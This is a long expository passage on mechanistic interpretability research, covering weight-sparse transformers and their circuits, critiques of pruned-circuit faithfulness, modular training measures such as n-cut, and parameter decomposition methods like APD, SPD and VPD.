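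## Transformers trained with few connections

An SAE limits how many latents are active at once, but not how many other latents each one influences. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes how to guarantee sparse connections by training a network whose weights are nearly all zero and treating its neurons and residual channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream) as the features. Such a network also has no interference weights, which are connections that exist only because two features overlap.

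Gao and colleagues trained transformers with few connections in November 2025, and their paper is the main test of the assumption that each feature interacts with few others.

### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight can return if an update makes it large enough. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

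Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most parts of the network. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much worsened them. The experiment therefore combines two assumptions, sparse weights and sparse activations, although the limit on weights is far stricter.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because `.add` follows a set and `+=` follows a string.

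For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. Every node gets a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The search then adjusts all the switches together to reduce

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

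where c sets the price of each node. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges, and the average number of edges over the 20 tasks is the paper's measure of interpretability.

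At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. The gains were gradual, as we would expect if Gao is right in the dispute with Wentworth.

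### How the model closes a string

The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values from the tokens whose keys match best.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
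2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value.
3. The query from the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number on ordinary Python code. This raised the loss by 0.000026, less than a fifth of the increase from removing the query.

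The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections in the whole network, 9 of them in the circuit, so someone could perhaps find this mechanism by following the connections, without having the task in mind. The head's output also keeps its meaning on general code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example, and some other nodes in the circuit have more than one meaning outside the task.

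This channel's sign represents the type of quotation mark. An ordinary SAE would need two latents to represent this, because its latents can't be negative. So even in a circuit this clean, it's somewhat unclear whether there is one natural feature, "type of quotation mark", or two, one for each type.

### Counting brackets, and a failure it predicted

The model also has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects every opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far to measure depth. A second head converts the average to a yes-or-no answer by responding only when it is above a certain level.

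An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list continues to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the same cutoff classifies it as flat.

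The full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists in this way. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These results are among the strongest in the paper because nobody had used the failures to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may take an average too, although long lists could be hard for a small model for other reasons.

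This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. For a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type in two steps, the researchers found only a partly interpretable computation. They had chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took about a day to interpret.

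The other main limit is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running these models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as it does for comparable dense models, the same factor that Gao's critic on LessWrong gave for training. Better methods could reduce this, but graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. In his post, Gao treats having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

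### Circuits that pruning can invent

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on children's stories and repeated the comparison on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

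Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the model had to answer "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Modelling stories does not require this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the answers, took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned model, with the opposite sign.

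The clearest failure involved sentences of the form "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use either the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender to choose the pronoun. The full model was right on 89 per cent of sentences when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched.

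Pruning removes thousands of nodes whose effects partly cancel, so a search can get almost any answer by choosing which effects to leave uncancelled. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes.

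These results cast doubt on the 16-fold figure, because a search that rewards small circuits may partly measure how easily a model can be pruned into doing a task. They cast less doubt on the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted how the unpruned model would fail. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, which requires that nodes outside the circuit can be set to any value they take in ordinary text without affecting the result.

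### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without using chosen tasks or pruning. They remove one weight from an MLP and find the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions change most. They then give these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify when the weight matters.

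Removing one weight in Gao's model raises the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only where the current token is "import" or "from" reverses the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else reverses none of it, so "import or from" is an excellent description of where the weight matters. A description passes if restoring the weight where the description applies reverses at least 75 per cent of the increase, restoring it everywhere else reverses at most 25 per cent, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second and third conditions exclude descriptions that would otherwise pass by covering nearly all tokens.

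Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the descriptions on text that the language model had not seen. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model (Python) | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense, general text) | 5% | 0.4% |

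Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. But the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights to explain, and few of them matter much individually. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test.

Most nonzero weights have no reliable description, even in the sparse models. Some may have a role that the programs can't express, because the programs mostly check the current token and its neighbours and can't test for something like "refers to a person". The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

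Single weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and others for three-digit numbers. "Detects digits" describes the neuron fairly well but leaves out distinctions that the network makes. Choosing whether to describe neurons or weights resembles choosing between a small and a large dictionary, except that training fixed both levels of detail and no researcher had to pick a size.

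### The missing comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gao claims more broadly that assuming sparse connections brings researchers closer to the true concepts than SAEs do. The paper does not test this directly, since its only baseline is the neurons and channels of dense models, which everyone in the dispute expects to be tangled.

Gao and colleagues mention SAEs only when discussing earlier work, where they note that circuits made of SAE latents have needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Another method, which uses transcoders, produces smaller graphs but needs a new one for each prompt, because the connections that hold for all inputs are too noisy. By contrast, Gao stresses in the announcement that one weight-sparse circuit covers every input to a task.

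This difference is large enough to be suggestive, but the studies used different models, tasks and kinds of edge. A direct test would be to train SAEs or transcoders on the dense Python models, prune their latents on the same 20 tasks and check both sets of circuits for the failures Drori found.

### The same features or a tidier network

A weight-sparse model is a new network, so studying its circuits may reveal little about the networks people use. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. Both have high loss on the same tokens, and their losses correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models with different seeds. But two networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons, just as the Clock and Pizza networks compute the same sums with different algorithms.

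Bridges are a more direct test. They are small maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one, before each attention layer and each MLP. A bridge from dense to sparse keeps only the largest values, so it works like an SAE whose latents are the channels of a functioning network. The sparse model and the bridges are trained together while the dense model stays fixed. Each bridge's output has to match the activations of the model it translates into, and predictions must stay close to the dense model's when one model starts a computation and the other finishes it.

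In their first edit, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The second edit changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. This raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply.

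The dense model therefore has directions for these properties that affect its predictions, though a probe trained on labelled examples might also find such directions. The edits don't show that the dense model computes the properties in the same steps as the sparse model, and the joint training pushed the sparse model to resemble the dense one. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand.

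In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with dense weights, but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire at a time. Its neurons scored 0.87 for automated readability, compared with 0.61 for those of a dense model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of its predictions. Circuits with few neurons can therefore arise without sparse weights, but these circuits still have many connections, since each neuron has about 500.

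They then trained a dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. The imitation was fairly accurate, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. One neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is what happens in dense networks. Because this MLP was trained to imitate a sparse layer, the experiment shows that a dense network can encode a sparse one this way, but not whether ordinary training produces networks that do.

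The sparse layer is also a good test for dictionaries because its parts are known. Every output of the layer is a sum of 8 directions from a fixed list, exactly as an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the right number of latents and the right L0, but its closest directions had an average overlap of only 0.47 with the true ones. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71, and it also did better than the SAE with other settings and designs. Activation sparsity was a correct assumption here but wasn't enough to recover the true directions, and information about the layer's computation helped a good deal.

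### Sparse connections between SAE latents

Three methods look for sparse connections in models that already exist. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. They then measure how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. The table of these dependencies is called the Jacobian. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j increases slightly. The loss adds a penalty on these entries to the two reconstruction errors:

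loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|)

Here x is the MLP's input, y is its output, and k is the number of latents active on each side. With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token, but only those linking active latents can be nonzero. With k = 32, that is at most 1,024 entries, which makes the method practical. In one test, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

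On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty removed many of the dependencies between latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It also worked much better on trained models than on the same models with random weights, so sparse connections seem to reflect something the network learned. Automated readability scores, by contrast, are often similar for trained and random models.

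The latents were about as readable as those of ordinary SAEs. A sparse Jacobian also can't determine the right directions by itself. Suppose an MLP passes on two quantities unchanged. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees in both dictionaries, each output latent still depends on exactly one input latent, and the penalty stays the same. The method therefore relies on activation sparsity to distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones, so it has the weaknesses of that assumption.

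### Sparse connections without a larger dictionary

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find features without relying on activation sparsity. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but that the features don't line up with the neurons. Under these assumptions, the features can be found by choosing better axes.

The method starts at the network's last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it applies principal component analysis, drops directions in which the activations hardly vary, and rescales the rest so that the activations vary equally along them. It then uses the Jacobian to find the directions with the most influence on the next layer, aligns the axes with them, and drops directions that have no influence. The researchers hoped this would also leave few connections between layers, but they had not proved that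 it leaves the fewest possible.

The method worked fairly well on small networks that classify images. About 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved nearly all the accuracy, fewer than principal component analysis needed. In each layer, a single direction captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which principal component analysis spread over several. In networks that do modular addition, the new axes needed fewer connections through the attention layer in all five networks, but through the MLP in only three.

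On GPT-2 Small, the method gave little improvement. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove almost as many using principal components. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. They judged SAE latents easier to interpret.

This is evidence against the combination of sparse connections and a small set of features. It is weaker evidence against sparse connections alone, because a language model with more features than dimensions has no set of axes that separates them all.

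### Splitting each weight matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in the weights themselves. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from some of the matrix's inputs and writes to some of its outputs. The method chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the model's activations.

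Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, in several Qwen2.5 models and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the circuits with those from transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well. Their circuits needed far fewer connections to do the same tasks, and the decomposition used less than 1 per cent as much data. Counting connections favours their method by design, since a transcoder latent normally connects to every input and output. But they also report that their circuits generally needed fewer units, and comparing units is fairer.

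They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights. The modified GPT-2 had a loss of 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 after training on more than 100 times as much data. On two of four tasks, circuits from the two models were similar in size. On the other two, ablating the weight-sparse model's circuits hardly reduced its performance or even improved it, while ablating the modified GPT-2's circuits reduced its performance.

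This is a weak test of Gao's approach, however, because only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in Gao's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues left out activation sparsity. Their own units are far from sparse by Gao's standard. In the single-matrix test on GPT-2, they used half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, or about 1.2 million. If that matrix has about 770 units, the average per matrix in their full set of output layers, each unit has some 1,500 connections, compared with a total of 41 for the four components at the centre of the string circuit.

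There is also little evidence so far that the units are natural features. In a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at six of the most important units and linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two seemed to respond to syntax and to names. They caution against assuming that every unit has one meaning or works independently. A model's weights can evidently be described compactly in terms of connections even when the connected units are still mixtures of features.

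## Networks trained to form modules

A network can have few connections and still not divide into parts. If every neuron had only two outgoing connections, each to a random neuron, a researcher who followed them from one starting point would soon reach most of the network. In a modular network, most connections, or at least the strong ones, stay within groups of neurons, so the researcher could study one group at a time.

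### A measure of modularity

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut. They ignore the signs of the weights and compare the weight that leaves each group with the group's volume:

n-cut = (weight leaving group 1 / volume of group 1) + (weight leaving group 2 / volume of group 2) + …

A group's volume is the sum of all the weights attached to each of its neurons, so a weight between two members counts twice.

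Suppose a network has six neurons in three layers of two, which form a left column and a right column. Each neuron has a weight of 4 to the next neuron in its own column and a weight of 1 to the next neuron in the other column. The left column contains two weights of 4, which count twice and contribute 16 to its volume. Four weights of 1 cross between the columns and contribute another 4. The right column is the same, so

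n-cut = 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4

If all eight weights were equal, the n-cut would be 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the chance that a connection picked with probability proportional to its strength leads out of its group. That chance is 20 per cent in the first network and 50 per cent in the second.

### Ordinary networks

Filan and colleagues used an algorithm to look for groups with a low n-cut in networks that were not trained to be modular. They compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer, which keeps the same mix of strong and weak weights but changes their arrangement.

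In one test, ten small networks were trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. During further training, 90 per cent of their weights were removed, and their neurons were then divided into ten groups. The average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 for copies with shuffled weights, and every network was more modular than all 320 of its copies. But an n-cut of 6.69 means a connection leads out of its group 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent after shuffling. An earlier paper on the same method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls such networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its results also depended on the data. Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, five were less modular than all their shuffled copies.

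Filan and colleagues also tested whether modular wiring comes from independent computations. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, they were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it was useful to process each half separately. The networks that added digits were more modular relative to their shuffled copies than the networks that named digits, although their n-cuts were no lower. Wiring seems to reflect the structure of a task only weakly.

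### Modules in the wiring and modules with a function

A group of strongly connected neurons may not perform a distinct function. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They grouped neurons by their connections or by the similarity of their responses, then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

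Unusually many of the groups were important, meaning that accuracy fell sharply without them. A single artificial image could also activate a whole group more strongly than it could a random one, which suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related visual patterns. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes of object, such as dogs or trucks. Ablating a group tended to reduce accuracy more evenly across the classes than ablating random neurons did.

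Conversely, separate functions can share the same neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next, trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. For two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, they looked for two parts of the network that could each be ablated to harm only one task. In networks with a smooth activation function called tanh, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on their index of separation. Rotating the axes before dividing them raised the score to 0.37, and allowing axes that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47.

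A measure based on neurons, such as the n-cut, would miss this kind of module. But Saha and colleagues used the answers to both tasks to train their axes, so the method can only confirm a division that someone has already thought of. They report a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models, which they tested by checking which sentences lay close together in each subspace.

### Groups in language models

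*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that neurons in transformers mostly specialise in one function and that neurons with the same function gather in groups. Disturbing a group significantly affected its function. The groups settled early in training, before the individual neurons did.

SAE latents form groups too. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of an SAE's about 16,000 latents fired within the same 256 tokens. They then grouped latents that tended to fire together. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than expected by chance.

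These groups, like the readable latents of random networks, may come from the text, since computer code and parliamentary debates use different words. Li and colleagues checked their results against shuffled labels and random directions, but neither control removes the effect of the text. An SAE trained on a random network would be a better control. Latents can also fire in the same document without exchanging information, so these groups are not modules in the wiring sense.

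*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups the latents of Gemma and Llama models by function and finds that the groups do better on new datasets than a baseline made from neurons. This supports Gao's view that latents are a better starting point than neurons, but it doesn't show that the models themselves are divided into these groups.

### Brain-inspired modular training

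In a brain, long connections cost energy and space, while in an ordinary artificial network all connections cost the same. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, propose a training method that makes long connections more expensive:

1. Give every neuron a position. Neurons in one layer lie along a line, and the layers are a fixed distance apart.
2. Add a penalty to the loss. For each connection, multiply the absolute value of the weight by the connection's length, then add up the results.
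3. Every 200 steps or so, take the neurons with the largest total weights and try swapping each with others in its layer. Keep the swap that reduces the penalty most, if there is one.

The training loss is

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of length × |weight|)

with a similar small penalty on the constants that each neuron adds. If all lengths were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, so the method assumes sparse connections as well as modularity.

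A swap exchanges two neurons' positions along with all their connections, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5 and a length of 3, giving a penalty of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a swap shortens the connection to a length of 1, the penalty immediately falls to 0.5. Without swaps, training would have to weaken the long connection and build a short one elsewhere, and it can get stuck partway through.

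Liu and colleagues tested the method on formulas whose parts they knew. In one, the first output was x₂² + sin(πx₄) and the second was (x₁ + x₃)³, so the outputs had no inputs in common. The trained network split into two separate parts, each with the right inputs. Another network had to compute a distance,

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

and one of its layers had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the root. The penalty contains no information about roots or distances, so this is a point in favour of Gao's view that a crude assumption can reveal real structure. The prediction error on the distance formula was about 11 times as high as without the method, but still small. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent.

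### What the modules do in arithmetic

The method also produced three visible modules in a network that added numbers modulo 59. Two of them arranged the numbers in circles, a pattern other researchers had found by different means, and the third arranged them in a bow tie. Removing any one module reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the modules more likely add up their scores, as in the Clock algorithm. If three modules were voting and usually agreed, removing one should leave two that still get most answers right. On a single circle of 59 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the answers beside it score 0.994, so one circle barely separates them. When circles put the numbers in different orders, the right answer has different neighbours on each, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

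A network trained on the 24 ways to reorder four objects gave more mixed evidence. One neuron's value was the sign of the reordering, a long-established mathematical concept that equals +1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The network's nine active neurons were a poor match for a standard description of the reorderings as 3-by-3 matrices, even though those matrices also have nine entries. The best linear map from the matrices to the neurons left an error of 0.56, where 0 is a perfect fit. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network combined several descriptions into one with more zeros. If so, the penalty influenced which features the network learned, as Wentworth would expect.

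### How much comes from modularity

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) separated the effects of distance and sparsity. Nainani trained networks on MNIST in several ways and searched each for two circuits, one that detects closed loops to tell 8 from 3 and one that detects straight lines to tell 4 from 9. The mismatch in the table is the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's.

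| Training | Mismatch, loops | Mismatch, lines | Connections left out of the loop circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty. Adding distance and swaps helped with loops but barely changed the mismatch for lines, although it made the circuits smaller. Methods with swaps needed about one and a half times as much memory in training. Nainani warns that reducing a network's connections could make its neurons more polysemantic, in which case smaller circuits would not be easier to understand.

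The original paper includes a small transformer that had to work out the slope of a line from one example. Several neurons correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Liu and colleagues left large language models to future work. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions by trial and error.

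### Training for clusters

A more direct approach is to penalise connections between groups. Filan and colleagues tried a penalty that is low when a network is easy to divide. In small networks with most weights removed, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. When no weights were removed, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy, but shuffled copies of those networks had an even lower n-cut, 8.14. The penalty had evidently changed the mix of strong and weak weights without arranging them into better groups.

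In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divide a network's neurons into equal blocks before training and penalise the connections between blocks. They assign neurons to blocks arbitrarily, which is reasonable because neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training. On CIFAR-10, the circuits for the ten classes had on average 61 per cent more parameters in ordinary networks than in modular ones. The researchers report no loss of overall performance on any of their tasks.

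They also trained GPT-2 Small with four blocks and tested each block with the other three switched off. About 30 per cent of samples needed all four blocks in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular one. But the paper defines the number of blocks a sample needs in two ways, as the number required for a correct answer and as the number that fail when used alone. By the second definition, a count of one means that each of the other three blocks can give the right answer by itself, so those three would be duplicating one another's work rather than specialising.

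Golechha and colleagues argue that modules also reduce the number of features a layer can hold, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a layer had room for 100 million such directions, a quarter of the layer would have room for only the fourth root of that, or 100, and four separate quarters would hold 400 in total. They see this reduction as an advantage because an SAE would have fewer directions to search. But a language model that relies heavily on superposition might perform worse as a result, and tests on small image classifiers would not show this.

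### Whether the modules are concepts

The formulas provide the best evidence that modules can match real parts, but Liu and colleagues chose formulas with separable parts. Those tests show that the method works when the parts are separable, as it assumes, but not how often that is true of language.

The modules also depend on the random starting weights. In the network for modular addition, adding noise of about one millionth to these weights noticeably changed the later layers, and different seeds produced different numbers of modules. Some patterns recurred, such as groups of three neurons feeding into one. With fixed blocks, the researcher chooses the number of modules, so finding four modules is not evidence about the task.

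There is much less evidence for modularity than for activation sparsity, which researchers have tested in more ways and on much larger models. The largest model that Golechha and colleagues trained to be modular is GPT-2 Small. They left training SAEs on its modules to future work, so it is unclear whether assuming modularity leads to the same features as assuming sparsity.

Even a perfect division into modules would not identify the features, because it leaves open the choice of axes within each module. Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network has separable parts, but its parts are much smaller.

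## Splitting a model's weights into separately removable parts

Modular training divides a network along its neurons. Parameter decomposition instead treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for other lists, each easier to describe, that add up to it. Each of these parts can contribute a small amount to many weights in several layers, and two parts can contribute to the same weight.

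Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They argue that a single direction in the space of weights stores this fact, even though the fact may involve neurons in many layers. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but removing the direction should make no difference on any other input.

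An SAE describes only the results of the computation that the weights carry out. Any combination of weight parts is a valid set of weights for the original architecture. A transcoder, by contrast, is a new and usually much wider network, so it may compute things in a way the original could not.

### What the parts have to satisfy

In the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be simple. Later methods add the stricter condition that the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

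The later methods make the parts simple by using only rank-one matrices. Such a matrix has one direction v that it reads from and one direction u that it writes to. For an input x, it contributes

(v · x) u

where v · x multiplies the matching entries of v and x and adds the results. A weight matrix is then approximately the sum of many such parts, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

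In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, the matrix that stores the features has three columns, d₁, d₂ and d₃. Keeping one column and setting the other two to zero gives a rank-one part. If only the second feature is present, the first and third parts receive zero as input, so removing them changes nothing. Standard matrix factorizations produce at most two parts for a matrix with two rows, so they cannot find all three.

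### Toy models with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a network of this kind with five features in two dimensions. The parts it found had an average overlap of 0.998 with the true columns, but were about 11 per cent too short. The method needed a lot of compute because each part was as large as the whole network, and it was brittle because researchers had to choose in advance how many parts would be active.

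*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which splits the weights into rank-one parts and removes the unneeded ones by random amounts during training. On the same network, the overlap rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within 1 per cent of the true ones.

They also inserted a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A transcoder could describe this layer with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs. SPD used exactly two parts, the minimum for a two-dimensional layer, although more were available.

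Another test shows that even a toy network's mechanisms can be uncertain. The network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. For the weights leading into the neurons, both methods found one part per input. For the weights leading out, APD found about one part per input, while SPD found 50 parts that were active together and effectively formed a single block. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. They now think APD's answer was wrong because the number of active parts was badly chosen.

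Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained only on induction, and SPD recovered the expected circuit of two attention heads. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, one about Tiger Woods and golf and one about Kobe Bryant and basketball. Removing one or two directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one sentence, with little effect on the other. With so little text, a decomposition can put new computations into weights that the two sentences don't use, so they added a loss term to discourage this.

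### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The method then multiplies the part's contribution by

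m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. If its importance is 0, it can be on, off or anything in between, and the model's predictions should stay the same.

Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together to reduce

loss = 0.5 A + 0.5 R + 0.0002 M + 0.0001 F + 10⁷ D

- R is the change in the model's predictions when every r is random.
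- A is the change when a search procedure, the adversary, adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible.
- M adds up the importance values, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, it comes closer to counting the parts in use.
- F adds a penalty on parts that are important at many positions.
- D is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. Whatever is left over counts as an extra part with an importance of 0, so it has to be removable too.

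F is included because a single rank-one part can serve two unrelated purposes. Suppose each purpose arises at 50 positions in a batch. M is the same whether one part covers all 100 positions or two parts cover 50 each. Before averaging, F is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666, for the single part, and 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567, for the two, so minimizing F favors separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think this is the best measure of simplicity, and say that finding a principled one remains an open problem.

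Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the weights it helps to describe. It also reads the whole passage, including tokens after the one in question. A network that powerful could produce good results by choosing a convenient set of parts for each input, so the removal tests are especially important.

### Why free removal should prevent splitting

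Without these tests, a decomposition could reconstruct the model's outputs perfectly and still be useless. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table, which has a separate invented part for each training input. Each part produces the right output for its input and is marked as important for that input alone, so the reconstruction is perfect while using only one part at a time.

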